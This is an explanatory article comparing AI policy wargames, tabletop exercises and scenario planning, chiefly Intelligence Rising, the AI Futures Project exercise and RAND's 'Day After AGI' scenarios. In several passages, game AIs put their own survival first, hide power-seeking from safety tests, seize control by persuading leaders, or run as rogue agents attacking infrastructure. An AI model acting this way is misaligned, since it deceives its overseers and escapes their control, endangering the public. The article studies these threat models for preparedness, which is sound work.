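# Intelligence Rising compared with other AI wargames, tabletop exercises and scenario methods

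## How Intelligence Rising is played

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build very advanced AI. Small teams play the governments of the United States and China and two large technology companies, usually one from each country. Over about four hours they fund research, bargain, spy on one another and sometimes go to war, while a decade or so passes in the game. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed it, mainly to teach people who will have to make decisions about AI.

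Intelligence Rising belongs to a much older family of wargames and tabletop exercises. A wargame is an exercise in which players' decisions meet opposition and change what happens next. Companies also hold wargames to prepare for broken supply chains and cyberattacks. In a tabletop exercise, which lasts hours rather than days, people sit around a table in assigned roles and respond to a developing situation. The facilitator runs the session, narrates events and usually decides how players' actions turn out. This last job is called adjudication, and it can be done by judgement, fixed rules, dice or a mixture. A full-scale military wargame may need a group of adjudicators and a year of preparation, whereas one person can often manage a tabletop exercise.

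Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, class Intelligence Rising as a tabletop exercise "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes", though they think it also helps people explore plausible futures. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge institute where much of the work took place, says in *Intelligence Rising* that the game should make "radically transformative AI" feel plausible to policy teams and students, and teach them the main lessons of research on AI governance. It also lets the designers study how these players reason about a contest with many sides. Radically transformative AI is the most advanced technology in the game, with effects on society comparable to those of the industrial or agricultural revolution.

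### From free-form role-play to fixed rules

Intelligence Rising grew out of a role-play on AI strategy that Shahar Avin of CSER tried out in July 2017 with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It had three players and, according to CSER, "did not end well". Avin went on to develop the exercise with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. For two years it had almost no rules. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using a random number generator. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes one such game, in which three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income, the first 10,000 Chinese settlers leaving for Mars, and an artificial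 general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI able to do any intellectual task a human can) whose safety was disputed.

Free-form play produced many stories but made it hard to find patterns across them, and every outcome depended on how one facilitator understood the world. In September 2019 the designers and several collaborators therefore held a five-day design sprint in Oxford, which produced the first structured version. It had eight characters: a president and a defence chief for each of the two countries, and a chief executive and a head of the AI lab for each of two companies, Alphabet and Tencent. A second sprint followed in February 2020. The pandemic then forced the game online, and testing began in April on Google Slides and the chat service Discord. The online edition simplified the research rules and added formal conditions for winning and losing. This section describes its core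 rules, which stayed much the same until at least July 2024, even after in-person games resumed in 2022.

In 2023 the team added a "policy tree", which reflects newer scholarship on how to govern the most advanced AI systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with the policy tree out of their study of 43 sessions, and they do not explain how the tree works. Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity founded in 2022, now manages the game. The original contributors transferred their rights in the game to the charity in 2024.

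By 2025 the in-person game used cards and dice and took four to five hours, or three in a shortened form, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he hoped to play it with members of the Trump administration. *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. *Science 2030*, by Brammer, Vora and colleagues, reports that more than 250 people have played Intelligence Rising. That figure looks low, since the 43 games in the 2025 study included five conference sessions of 20 to 60 players, and the other 38 usually had eight to twelve. *Science 2030* also introduces a sister game about AI in scientific research, which the charity designed with Google DeepMind. The charity, DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency demonstrated that game in June 2026 at a SXSW London session announced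 in *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026).

### What happens in a turn

A typical team has two or three people. The players' briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, describe a game of four to six rounds of about 30 minutes, and each round, or turn, stands for two years.

Every team has a score for each of four resources. Hard power is military force. Soft power is influence, which a team can use to shape public opinion, attract researchers or get a law passed. Cyber power is the ability to hack and to defend against hackers. Budget is money, which a team can turn into more of the other three. Teams also have a stock of AI "talent", a single number that covers researchers, data and computing power.

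Each turn opens with negotiation. Players walk over to other teams, or open a private video call, to trade promises and make threats, none of which are binding. Each team then chooses two policy actions, at least one of which must be public. An action can be anything the players can describe, such as a tax, a treaty, a recruitment drive or an invasion. The limit of two is meant to make attention scarce, so a government that wants to regulate AI, rearm and win an election in the same two years has to drop something.

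The team also assigns all of its talent to research, openly or in secret. The rules here are much tighter, because research follows a technology tree, a fixed chart of which advances must come before others. The online version has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each lane has numbered levels, and basic research at one level unlocks products, capabilities and eventually the next level. On the sample cards in the briefing slides, for example, a general language model adds one point of talent and unlocks a text-completion product (one point of budget) and automated propaganda (one point of soft power). The two forms of radically transformative AI are at level four. One is AGI, which in this game means a system that acts on its own in pursuit of goals. The other is "comprehensive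 AI services", a broad collection of specialised systems that together cover what a general one could do.

No team knows what the others have chosen until all have committed. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, giving the results of secret moves only to the team that made them. Six-sided dice decide uncertain outcomes, and a five or a six counts as a success. In the 2020 version, each unit of talent on a project gave the team one die. If a single success is enough, one die gives a 33% chance, two give 56%, three 70% and four 80%, so the second unit of talent adds far more than the fourth. A team that spreads its researchers over many projects will, on average, succeed at more projects than one that puts them all on a single breakthrough, but each of its projects is more likely to fail.

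Finally, the facilitator narrates the two years that have just passed. New technology often brings "concerns", predefined harms such as disinformation or job losses, which players can use later actions to reduce. Unaddressed concerns and hostile acts between the great powers lower global stability, a shared score that starts at 7 out of 10. Gruetzemacher and colleagues deliberately designed the game so that, unless governments regulate or plan ahead, companies keep racing and governments spend their turns dealing with the resulting harms.

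The designers also chose the speed of research. Avin and colleagues admitted that the game squeezes dramatic change into a nearly foreseeable political future, partly because nobody could convincingly role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100, and they told players this in every debriefing. The designers were later surprised that real AI progress had been closer to the game's pace than to their own median estimates.

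The United States holds an election every second turn, or every four years of game time. A die roll decides the result, but the facilitator takes account of the economy, unrest over unemployment, foreign meddling and other events in the game. If the other party wins the presidency, the same players must continue as that party.

### How a game ends

A team wins by getting one of its four resources three points above the next-highest team's and holding that lead for a full turn, or by safely developing AGI or comprehensive AI services. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if anyone develops either technology without sufficient safety measures.

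A dice roll decides whether the second danger occurs. The technology tree includes safety research, which competes with everything else for talent, and a team that neglects it faces worse odds in the final roll. If several teams finish on the same turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. Even when teams keep a treaty to slow down until safety is assured, they usually still have to roll, because the designers do not want to suggest that agreement between governments would by itself solve the technical problem. Facilitators differed somewhat in how much they let a given amount of safety research improve the odds.

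### An invented turn

The following turn is an illustration. The moves resemble ones that players often make, but the numbers come from no real game.

In the fourth turn, global stability has fallen to 5. China has 5 points of cyber power, the United States 4 and Alphabet 3. Alphabet also has six units of talent and has finished level two of the trial-and-error lane. During the negotiation, Alphabet's players assure the American government that they are concentrating on consumer products.

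Then the teams commit to their actions. China's public action is a naval blockade that stops chip exports from Taiwan, and its secret one is a cyber operation to copy Alphabet's research. Alphabet openly puts two units of talent into a product and secretly puts four into a level-three technology. The American team, with an election due, devotes both its actions to the economy. Up to this point, the rules have mostly governed play. They limit each team to two actions, require one of them to be public, make Alphabet use all its talent, and allow it to attempt level three because level two is complete.

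The facilitator has to decide how much China's hard power helps its blockade, and allows three dice. One shows a six, so the blockade holds. The facilitator takes two points off global stability, which falls to 3, and rules that American companies will lose research capacity. An immediate chip shortage would cut Alphabet's secret project from four dice to two, and its chance of success from 80% to 56%. But the facilitator reasons that the company already owns the chips it needs for this work, and lets it roll all four dice. One comes up five, so Alphabet has its breakthrough.

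The theft is resolved next. China has more cyber power than Alphabet, so the facilitator, again using discretion, gives it two dice, and one succeeds. Because everything in a turn happens at the same time, the facilitator must also decide whether the technology was finished when the hackers reached it. The facilitator decides that it was, tells the Chinese players privately and says nothing to Alphabet.

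The blockade becomes public, but the research and the theft stay secret. The facilitator judges that the chip shortage has hurt the president's party and lowers its odds in the election roll, which it loses. Under the rules, the game then continues because stability is above zero, no team leads any resource by three points, and nobody has reached level four. Alphabet believes it is alone in the lead, but China knows it is not. If the facilitator had ruled more strictly on the chips and the stolen files, the same dice rolls could have left both teams with nothing.

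### Who gets a seat

Players in Intelligence Rising represent two countries and two companies. When the game was still free-form, the designers tried many other actors, including armies, health services, universities, campaign groups, the EU and the UN. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that these were dropped because teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor directly regulate it had few actions open to them and seldom changed the outcome. They also argue that the smaller set of actors reflects reality, in which computing power and talent are concentrated in a handful of firms and the states that govern them.

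This is a reasonable case for a four-hour game, but it is weaker as evidence about the world. In a free-form game the facilitator decides what a protest movement or a UN resolution achieves, so if such teams achieved little, that may reflect the facilitator's assumptions as much as the real influence of protest movements. The game's designers, Avin and colleagues, acknowledged early on that its focus on the powerful was a shortcoming, and noted that other role-plays had built empathy by putting players in marginal positions. Nobody plays the AI systems either, although someone does in certain other exercises.

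The choice of companies also proved wrong, in a different way. The designers had bet on large firms such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, and new companies appeared only as outside shocks that the facilitator could introduce. The 2025 article acknowledges that start-ups were by then building the most innovative AI. Microsoft was a partial exception, since the designers had picked it largely for its billion-dollar investment in OpenAI in 2019. The original line-up accounted less well for the rise of firms that release their models openly, such as Mistral in France. The game has since partly caught up, and now includes DeepSeek, a company that did not exist when the designers met in Oxford in 2019. Axios lists DeepSeek and OpenAI as typical company teams, with Google or another firm added when there are enough players.

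## Exercises run by the AI Futures Project and RAND

Intelligence Rising simulates a decade or more of AI progress in an afternoon. The AI Futures Project and RAND run exercises for similar numbers of people, but theirs simulate a much shorter period. They also differ in who takes part, how fast AI improves and who decides what happens next.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project is a small non-profit that forecasts the future of AI. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to be a governance researcher at OpenAI. The group is best known for AI 2027, a written forecast in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Before publishing it, the group ran more than a dozen tabletop exercises and used what it learned when writing the forecast. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run over 30 exercises in total, with players who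 include congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The exercise takes about four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. In the original version, it opens in April 2027, partway through the AI 2027 story. An American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human. China has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and is running a copy. Research is speeding up on both sides. The designers start here because it is the last point in their forecast that they consider close to a solid prediction. They think major governments are unlikely to step in before this point but will consider extreme moves after it.

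Each player then takes a role, and most roles belong to one person, whereas in Intelligence Rising a team of two or three people runs a whole government or company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described a session with a dozen players, including the US president, the president's chief of staff and a man who represented the entire AI safety community. The roles in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event announced by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, include China, the press and public, and the leading AI company's leadership and safety team. The leadership and safety team are separate roles, so any argument between them happens in front of everyone.

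One participant also plays the AI. Adler had this role and began by rolling dice to set the AI's values. The organisers leave the AI's goals to chance because they, like Adler, believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. Adler's AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. It grew more capable every round, and Adler pointed out that a real superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would probably have had better plans than his.

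Intelligence Rising also uses dice to settle whether an advanced AI is safe, but the roll comes at the end and a bad result finishes the game, so nobody has to work out what an unsafe system would do. In the AI Futures exercise, the dice are rolled at the beginning, and the person playing the AI then spends hours pursuing the goals they produced while the other players try to work out whether they can trust the AI.

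Turns last about 30 minutes and cover one to three months. A full session spans between six months and two years, or at most one turn of Intelligence Rising. Players say what their characters do and aim for realism more than victory. The facilitator, called "Reality" in the Montréal game, plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain.

The exercise has no equivalent of Intelligence Rising's technology tree. AI improves at the pace the organisers forecast unless the players do something drastic, such as agreeing to a pause or bombing data centres. This makes the exercise a good way to think through what people might do if AI advanced very quickly, but not a way to judge whether it will advance that quickly.

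Most games end with superintelligence. According to the AI Futures Project, the AI sometimes follows human intentions and is sometimes misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Cyberattacks happen every time, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. The group gives no figures for these outcomes, so details of particular games come only from what players choose to write about them.

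The starting date has since moved. The Montréal game begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as its best engineers. The announcement does not explain the change. One likely reason is that April 2027 is now only months away. The later date is also closer to what the forecasters expect. In an update on its blog, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

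### One game that humans won and one that they lost

One player took part in two variants of the exercise, which ended in opposite ways. The first resembled "Plan A", a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, in which, Semafor reported, the group calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in research on the most advanced AI. The game assumed an American government more worried about AI and more competent than the player expects the real one to be. That government led an international agreement to stop, and the humans won easily.

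In the other variant, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily.

The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power than China, so if talks fail, it can still win the race by accepting some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore has reason to accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future. When China asks for a pause, it has little to offer an American government and a leading company that do not care about the risk. In the game, it could not even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. Kokotajlo thought that China could have bargained harder and earlier, but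 the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy.

The bargaining argument is plausible, but the two games do little to confirm it. Each version was played once in this comparison, by different people, and new dice rolls decided the AI's goals. In "Optimal China" the AI wanted power but had some ethical limits. A friendlier roll might have saved the humans, and a more aggressive Chinese player might have got a treaty. The organisers would have to play both versions many times, with comparable groups and the same AI goals, to find out how much the outcome depends on which government is worried.

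The "Optimal China" game was more useful for the problems it turned up. The American companies' safety tests missed the AI's desire for power because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. During a power struggle inside one company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who could write the AI's standing instructions. At another point, conventional missiles destroyed much of the world's stock of AI chips. This made Taiwan even more important, because each month of its chip production was now larger relative to the remaining stock. Each of these problems suggests something that a company or government could check now, though the game doesn't show that such events are likely.

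### Hurried rulings

A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's essay about how to build a large AI role-play, had played both an AI Futures wargame that took over six hours and another game that took about an hour and a half. They thought they had learned roughly as much from each. In both, they wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, but the results depended on quick, improvised rulings. They complained that a facilitator who must decide within minutes how a missile strike affects the world's chip supply will sometimes decide badly.

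The designer's essay is about a different game, The Endgame, in which about 40 people play companies, governments, investors, the public and AI over three rounds. The game had no system of resources, so the players for OpenAI could release a new model just by announcing it, and nobody knew in advance how much the facilitator would allow. The designer proposes limiting actions by giving each side fixed amounts of computing power, talent, capital, infrastructure and chip-making capacity.

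Intelligence Rising's designers took the same approach in 2019, when they replaced free-form play with scores and a technology tree. Such rules make rulings more consistent and easier to compare across games. However, someone has to choose the numbers, and a wrong number affects every game instead of one. Rules also handle unforeseen moves badly, and bringing out such moves is a large part of the AI Futures exercise's purpose. The exercise's short turns help a little, since a facilitator has to invent no more than three months of world history at a time. A written log of each ruling and the reason for it would help more, because outsiders could see which endings depended on a doubtful ruling.

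### How persuasive should the AI be?

The player from the "Optimal China" game thought afterward that AI could take over by persuasion quite early, before it was superhumanly persuasive. Past a certain level of capability, everyone who matters needs AI advisers to keep up with everyone else, and the AIs can exploit any conflict between humans. People under their influence may even rewrite the rules the AI is supposed to follow, making a fairly safe system dangerous. But the player doubted that real AI will be as persuasive as it is in these exercises.

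Recent experiments support both the worry and the doubt. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, had them discuss it by text for about 14 minutes, and then asked again. AI moved their views 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, a conversation with an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

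Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

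Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the game's scheming adviser. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinion had shifted by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise concludes that the large effects found in studies have not shown up in real politics.

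These results make it hard to believe that an AI could quickly persuade a whole population. They are weaker evidence about a president who consults an AI every day. The chatbot in the stealth experiment had to wait for its topic to come up, but a president would ask an AI adviser directly about the decision at hand, and the adviser could choose which facts to mention. Nobody in these experiments had to govern a country with an AI's help, and the exercise assumes a more capable AI than the ones the researchers used. A facilitator could reasonably make mass persuasion difficult but still allow that an AI might gain control over a leader who depends on it, perhaps deciding the outcome with a dice roll.

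### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND, an American research organisation that has long advised the US government, avoids most of these rulings by writing the whole story in advance. Its "Day After AGI" exercises take two hours and need no preparation from participants. Ten to 16 people usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting.

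The exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the group on a crisis involving AI. The members discuss what it means, consider options that their "staff" have drawn up and agree on advice for the president. In the second, they learn that the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and repeat the same steps. At the end, the facilitator asks them to look back at their first recommendations. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

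In RAND's exercises, all participants are on the same side, and nobody plays China, an AI company or the AI. The scenario fixes what AI can do and is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. Because RAND writes both turns beforehand, the group's advice in the first turn cannot affect what happens in the second, and there is almost nothing to adjudicate. The prewritten turns also mean that no opponent responds to what the participants decide, so these are tabletop exercises but not wargames.

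RAND can repeat its sessions and compare them. A dedicated notetaker follows each discussion, and analysts then look through the notes from several runs to find the questions on which the advice depended, the capabilities participants wished the government had, and the plans they wanted ready. RAND publishes the results in after-action reports. For Intelligence Rising, by contrast, Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on the experiences of the games' facilitators.

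### The robot insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of one of these scenarios. RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with small changes between runs.

When the first turn begins, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later, when the group learns that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and have started to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

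In all four sessions, participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a further Chinese move, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had launched it, they thought the United States and China would have to work together quickly to lock down networks. Participants thought these responses were incompatible, and they asked for a much better ability to trace AI-enabled attacks.

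Participants unsurprisingly wanted help identifying the culprit, since RAND had deliberately hidden it. The clash between the responses is more informative. A government that blamed China and sent forces towards Taiwan would struggle to ask China for help a week later, when it discovered that it was fighting an AI. Participants therefore also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

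Once they knew about the AI, all four groups wanted to attack it but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted a private channel for discussing rogue AI with the Chinese government to be set up before any crisis. One group noticed that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks the government needed to coordinate its response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree. Some members thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

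Fifty people took part, of whom 17 were current or former US government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The officials were unevenly spread across the groups. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, 11 in all, while the third had one current or former government staff member and 11 analysts. These different groups raised many of the same concerns, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, the exercise offers only limited evidence of how a real Principals Committee would behave, because most participants either had never worked in government or were there as analysts.

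Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants can trace the attack quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure. These more demanding tests could show whether a capability changes participants' advice, whereas the first four runs mostly show that participants would like to have it.

### Other crises and a European version

RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios by late 2025, according to its employee Rich Girven, who described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". On the page for its "Day After" AGI games, RAND now says it has run hundreds of sessions.

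*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario much closer to the subject of Intelligence Rising. China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has already built AGI and asks the government for support. Participants who were mainly worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American research or hold back China's. Those who were more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. This offer remained a recommendation in RAND's exercise, whereas a Chinese team in Intelligence Rising could have accepted or rejected it.

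The largest published set of runs used *Viral Uplift*, a scenario in which someone accidentally releases an AI-designed virus, causing a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants. The participants' highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

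RAND's European branch has since run the format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 officials at each session played members of a national cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model that the government had funded, for large numbers of cyberattacks. To act against its developer, ministers had to admit their own failure and damage a national champion. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer became of little use.

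The officials had no agreed thresholds for what counts as a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about what they were facing before they could respond. They also could not independently check how dangerous the model was and had to rely on what its developer told them. They wanted both problems fixed before a real crisis. These findings have an advantage over those from the robot insurgency exercise because every participant was a senior official who might one day have to handle such a crisis.

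| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project | RAND's "Day After AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is represented | Usually two governments and two companies, each run by a team | About a dozen roles, mostly for one person each, including the AI | Senior advisers or ministers of one government |
| Time covered | A decade or so, in two-year turns | Roughly six months to two years, in turns of one to three months | One crisis, in two turns |
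| Pace of AI progress | Players' research choices, a technology tree and dice | The organisers' forecast, unless players disrupt it | Fixed by the scenario |
| Who decides what happens | The facilitator, with rules and dice | The facilitator, with dice for uncertain outcomes | The scenario's writers, in advance |
| Main public record | A study based on facilitators' experiences of 43 games | Players' own accounts and a short summary by the organisers | After-action reports based on notes from each session |

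## Scenario planning and written forecasts

In scenario planning, a group writes several plausible futures and then asks how a plan would fare in each. The method needs no players or facilitator. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis about catastrophic risks from AI, recommends it because neither AI experts nor forecasters can reliably predict how the technology will develop. A strategy that works in several futures depends less on accurate forecasts.

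Scenario planning goes back to Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND in the 1950s and wrote out, step by step, how a nuclear war might start and what might follow. The oil company Shell adapted the idea for business. In the early 1970s its planners, led by Pierre Wack, described a future in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped. When prices jumped in 1973, Shell's managers had already discussed what to do. A company that writes several futures has a fair chance that one of them will resemble what happens, so the Shell case doesn't prove that scenarios work, although people often cite it as proof.

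### One policy in four futures

A planner starts with a decision and lists the factors that could affect how well it turns out. Some are important but almost certain, so they will be the same in every future. The planner looks for the ones that are both important and hard to predict, and combines them into a few coherent stories.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require a licence for any AI training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. It picks two uncertainties, whether AI improves quickly or slowly and whether a few companies or many can build the best systems, and combines them into four futures.

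| | A few companies have the best AI | Many groups have it |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | The licence is easy to enforce, but it prevents little harm and its cost keeps out smaller rivals. | Most harm comes from small or already published models, which the licence doesn't cover. |
| **Fast progress** | The government can stop a dangerous training run, if its inspectors can judge one model before the company has built the next. | Developers train their models abroad, and the licence works only if other countries adopt it too. |

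The licence is most valuable when progress is fast and concentrated, and does little when many groups have the best AI. The government can improve its plan without knowing which of the four futures is coming. Better defences against cyberattacks would help in all of them, and talks with other countries take years, so it makes sense to start both now. The government can also choose a warning sign to watch, such as how many months the best freely downloadable models are behind the best private ones. If that gap shrinks, the government should rely less on the licence.

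### From hundreds of combinations to five stories

The same two uncertainties organise *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published in 2025 as part of its project "Advanced AI: Possible Futures". The think tank used a more elaborate method to develop them. It began with 25 factors and kept nine that were fairly independent of one another, such as whether AI makes AI research at least three times faster and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, sign a binding safety agreement. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 possible combinations.

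The team then discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, working mostly with pairs and triplets of answers. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI has not greatly sped up AI research, because it thought governments would then not see AI as urgent enough. This judgement removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. It is debatable, since governments sometimes race for a weapon because they fear a rival will get it first.

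The team also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Readers therefore can't judge how dangerous the future is by counting the bad endings, and the centre deliberately gave no likelihoods.

The result is five scenarios with two endings each. In "Plateau", AI companies run short of good data and progress slows. One ending is a mild "AI winter", in which investors leave but cheap, modest AI becomes part of daily life. In the other, a research collective strips the safeguards from a freely downloadable model, and hackers use it to attack companies and local governments. Governments then ban publishing large models, but it is too late to recall those already online. The other four scenarios cover dominance by a few companies, international diplomacy,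 an arms race and a runaway acceleration of AI research.

Twenty outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, commented on the drafts. The centre excluded people who worked in industry. Its first draft assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Reviewers suggested that the rivals might instead settle into a long standoff, so the published scenario includes both endings.

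The British government narrowed down its possible scenarios in a similar way. For its first set, in 2023, it chose five uncertainties with two extremes each, which made 32 combinations. Thirteen passed a consistency check, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The new edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), adds a sixth uncertainty by separating how widely people use AI from how many jobs it displaces.

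This separation matters in two of the new scenarios, where AI matches most humans at most mental tasks. In "Augmented Growth", many new jobs appear and people remain involved in most work. In "Transformation Economy", AI replaces people in most tasks and much of the profit goes abroad. These futures would be hard to tell apart in Intelligence Rising, because nobody plays workers or ordinary employers and unemployment is one concern among many.

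All five British scenarios assume that the UK government does nothing new, so that each department can test its own policy against them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) attempts such testing by rating capabilities a government might need, such as containing a dangerous model already in use, across a wide range of crises. In the pilot, mobilising institutions at home and acting jointly with other countries scored well under almost every rule for setting priorities. The ranking is tentative because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

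Mengesha and colleagues also warn that the choice of scenarios can determine the result. The United States once based a national list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios. Twelve of them involved terrorism, which skewed the list toward that threat.

A workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 had a similar problem. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Participants considered five futures for 2030, built from three variables: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it and how many developers are leading the field. In one future AI stalled, and in another it became powerful but stopped short of AGI. In the other three, superintelligence was controlled by several rivals, by a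 single actor or by no one.

The main finding of *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. This conclusion was likely because the organisers had chosen scenarios to highlight neglected risks. The paper's comparison of responses is more informative. The three superintelligence scenarios involve very different dangers (war, global tyranny and human extinction), but the report recommends international cooperation for all three. A government could therefore start cooperating without first settling which danger is most likely.

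### A forecast with dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, by contrast, tells one detailed story, because the team wanted to predict the future as accurately as they could. They drafted it period by period until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. In the first finished ending, the race to superintelligence continues. They then wrote a second, more hopeful branch, in which the leading company slows down. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the text.

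So much detail makes a forecast less likely to come true in full. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of happening exactly as written. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged this trade-off but thought specific hypotheses were worth having even when a particular one was unlikely. Details also let people check a forecast against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, newer data had raised the figure to about 75%.

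When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. They then pushed their forecasts back, and began moving them earlier again in 2026. As late as August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates than before.

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts much more sharply. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company reaches this point when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

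The main reason was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution is now five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. This is good evidence for the story's central idea that AI would speed up its own development, but weaker evidence that the dates are precise. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave such a large speed-up by November less than a 4% chance, and the new dates depend heavily on one report about one company.

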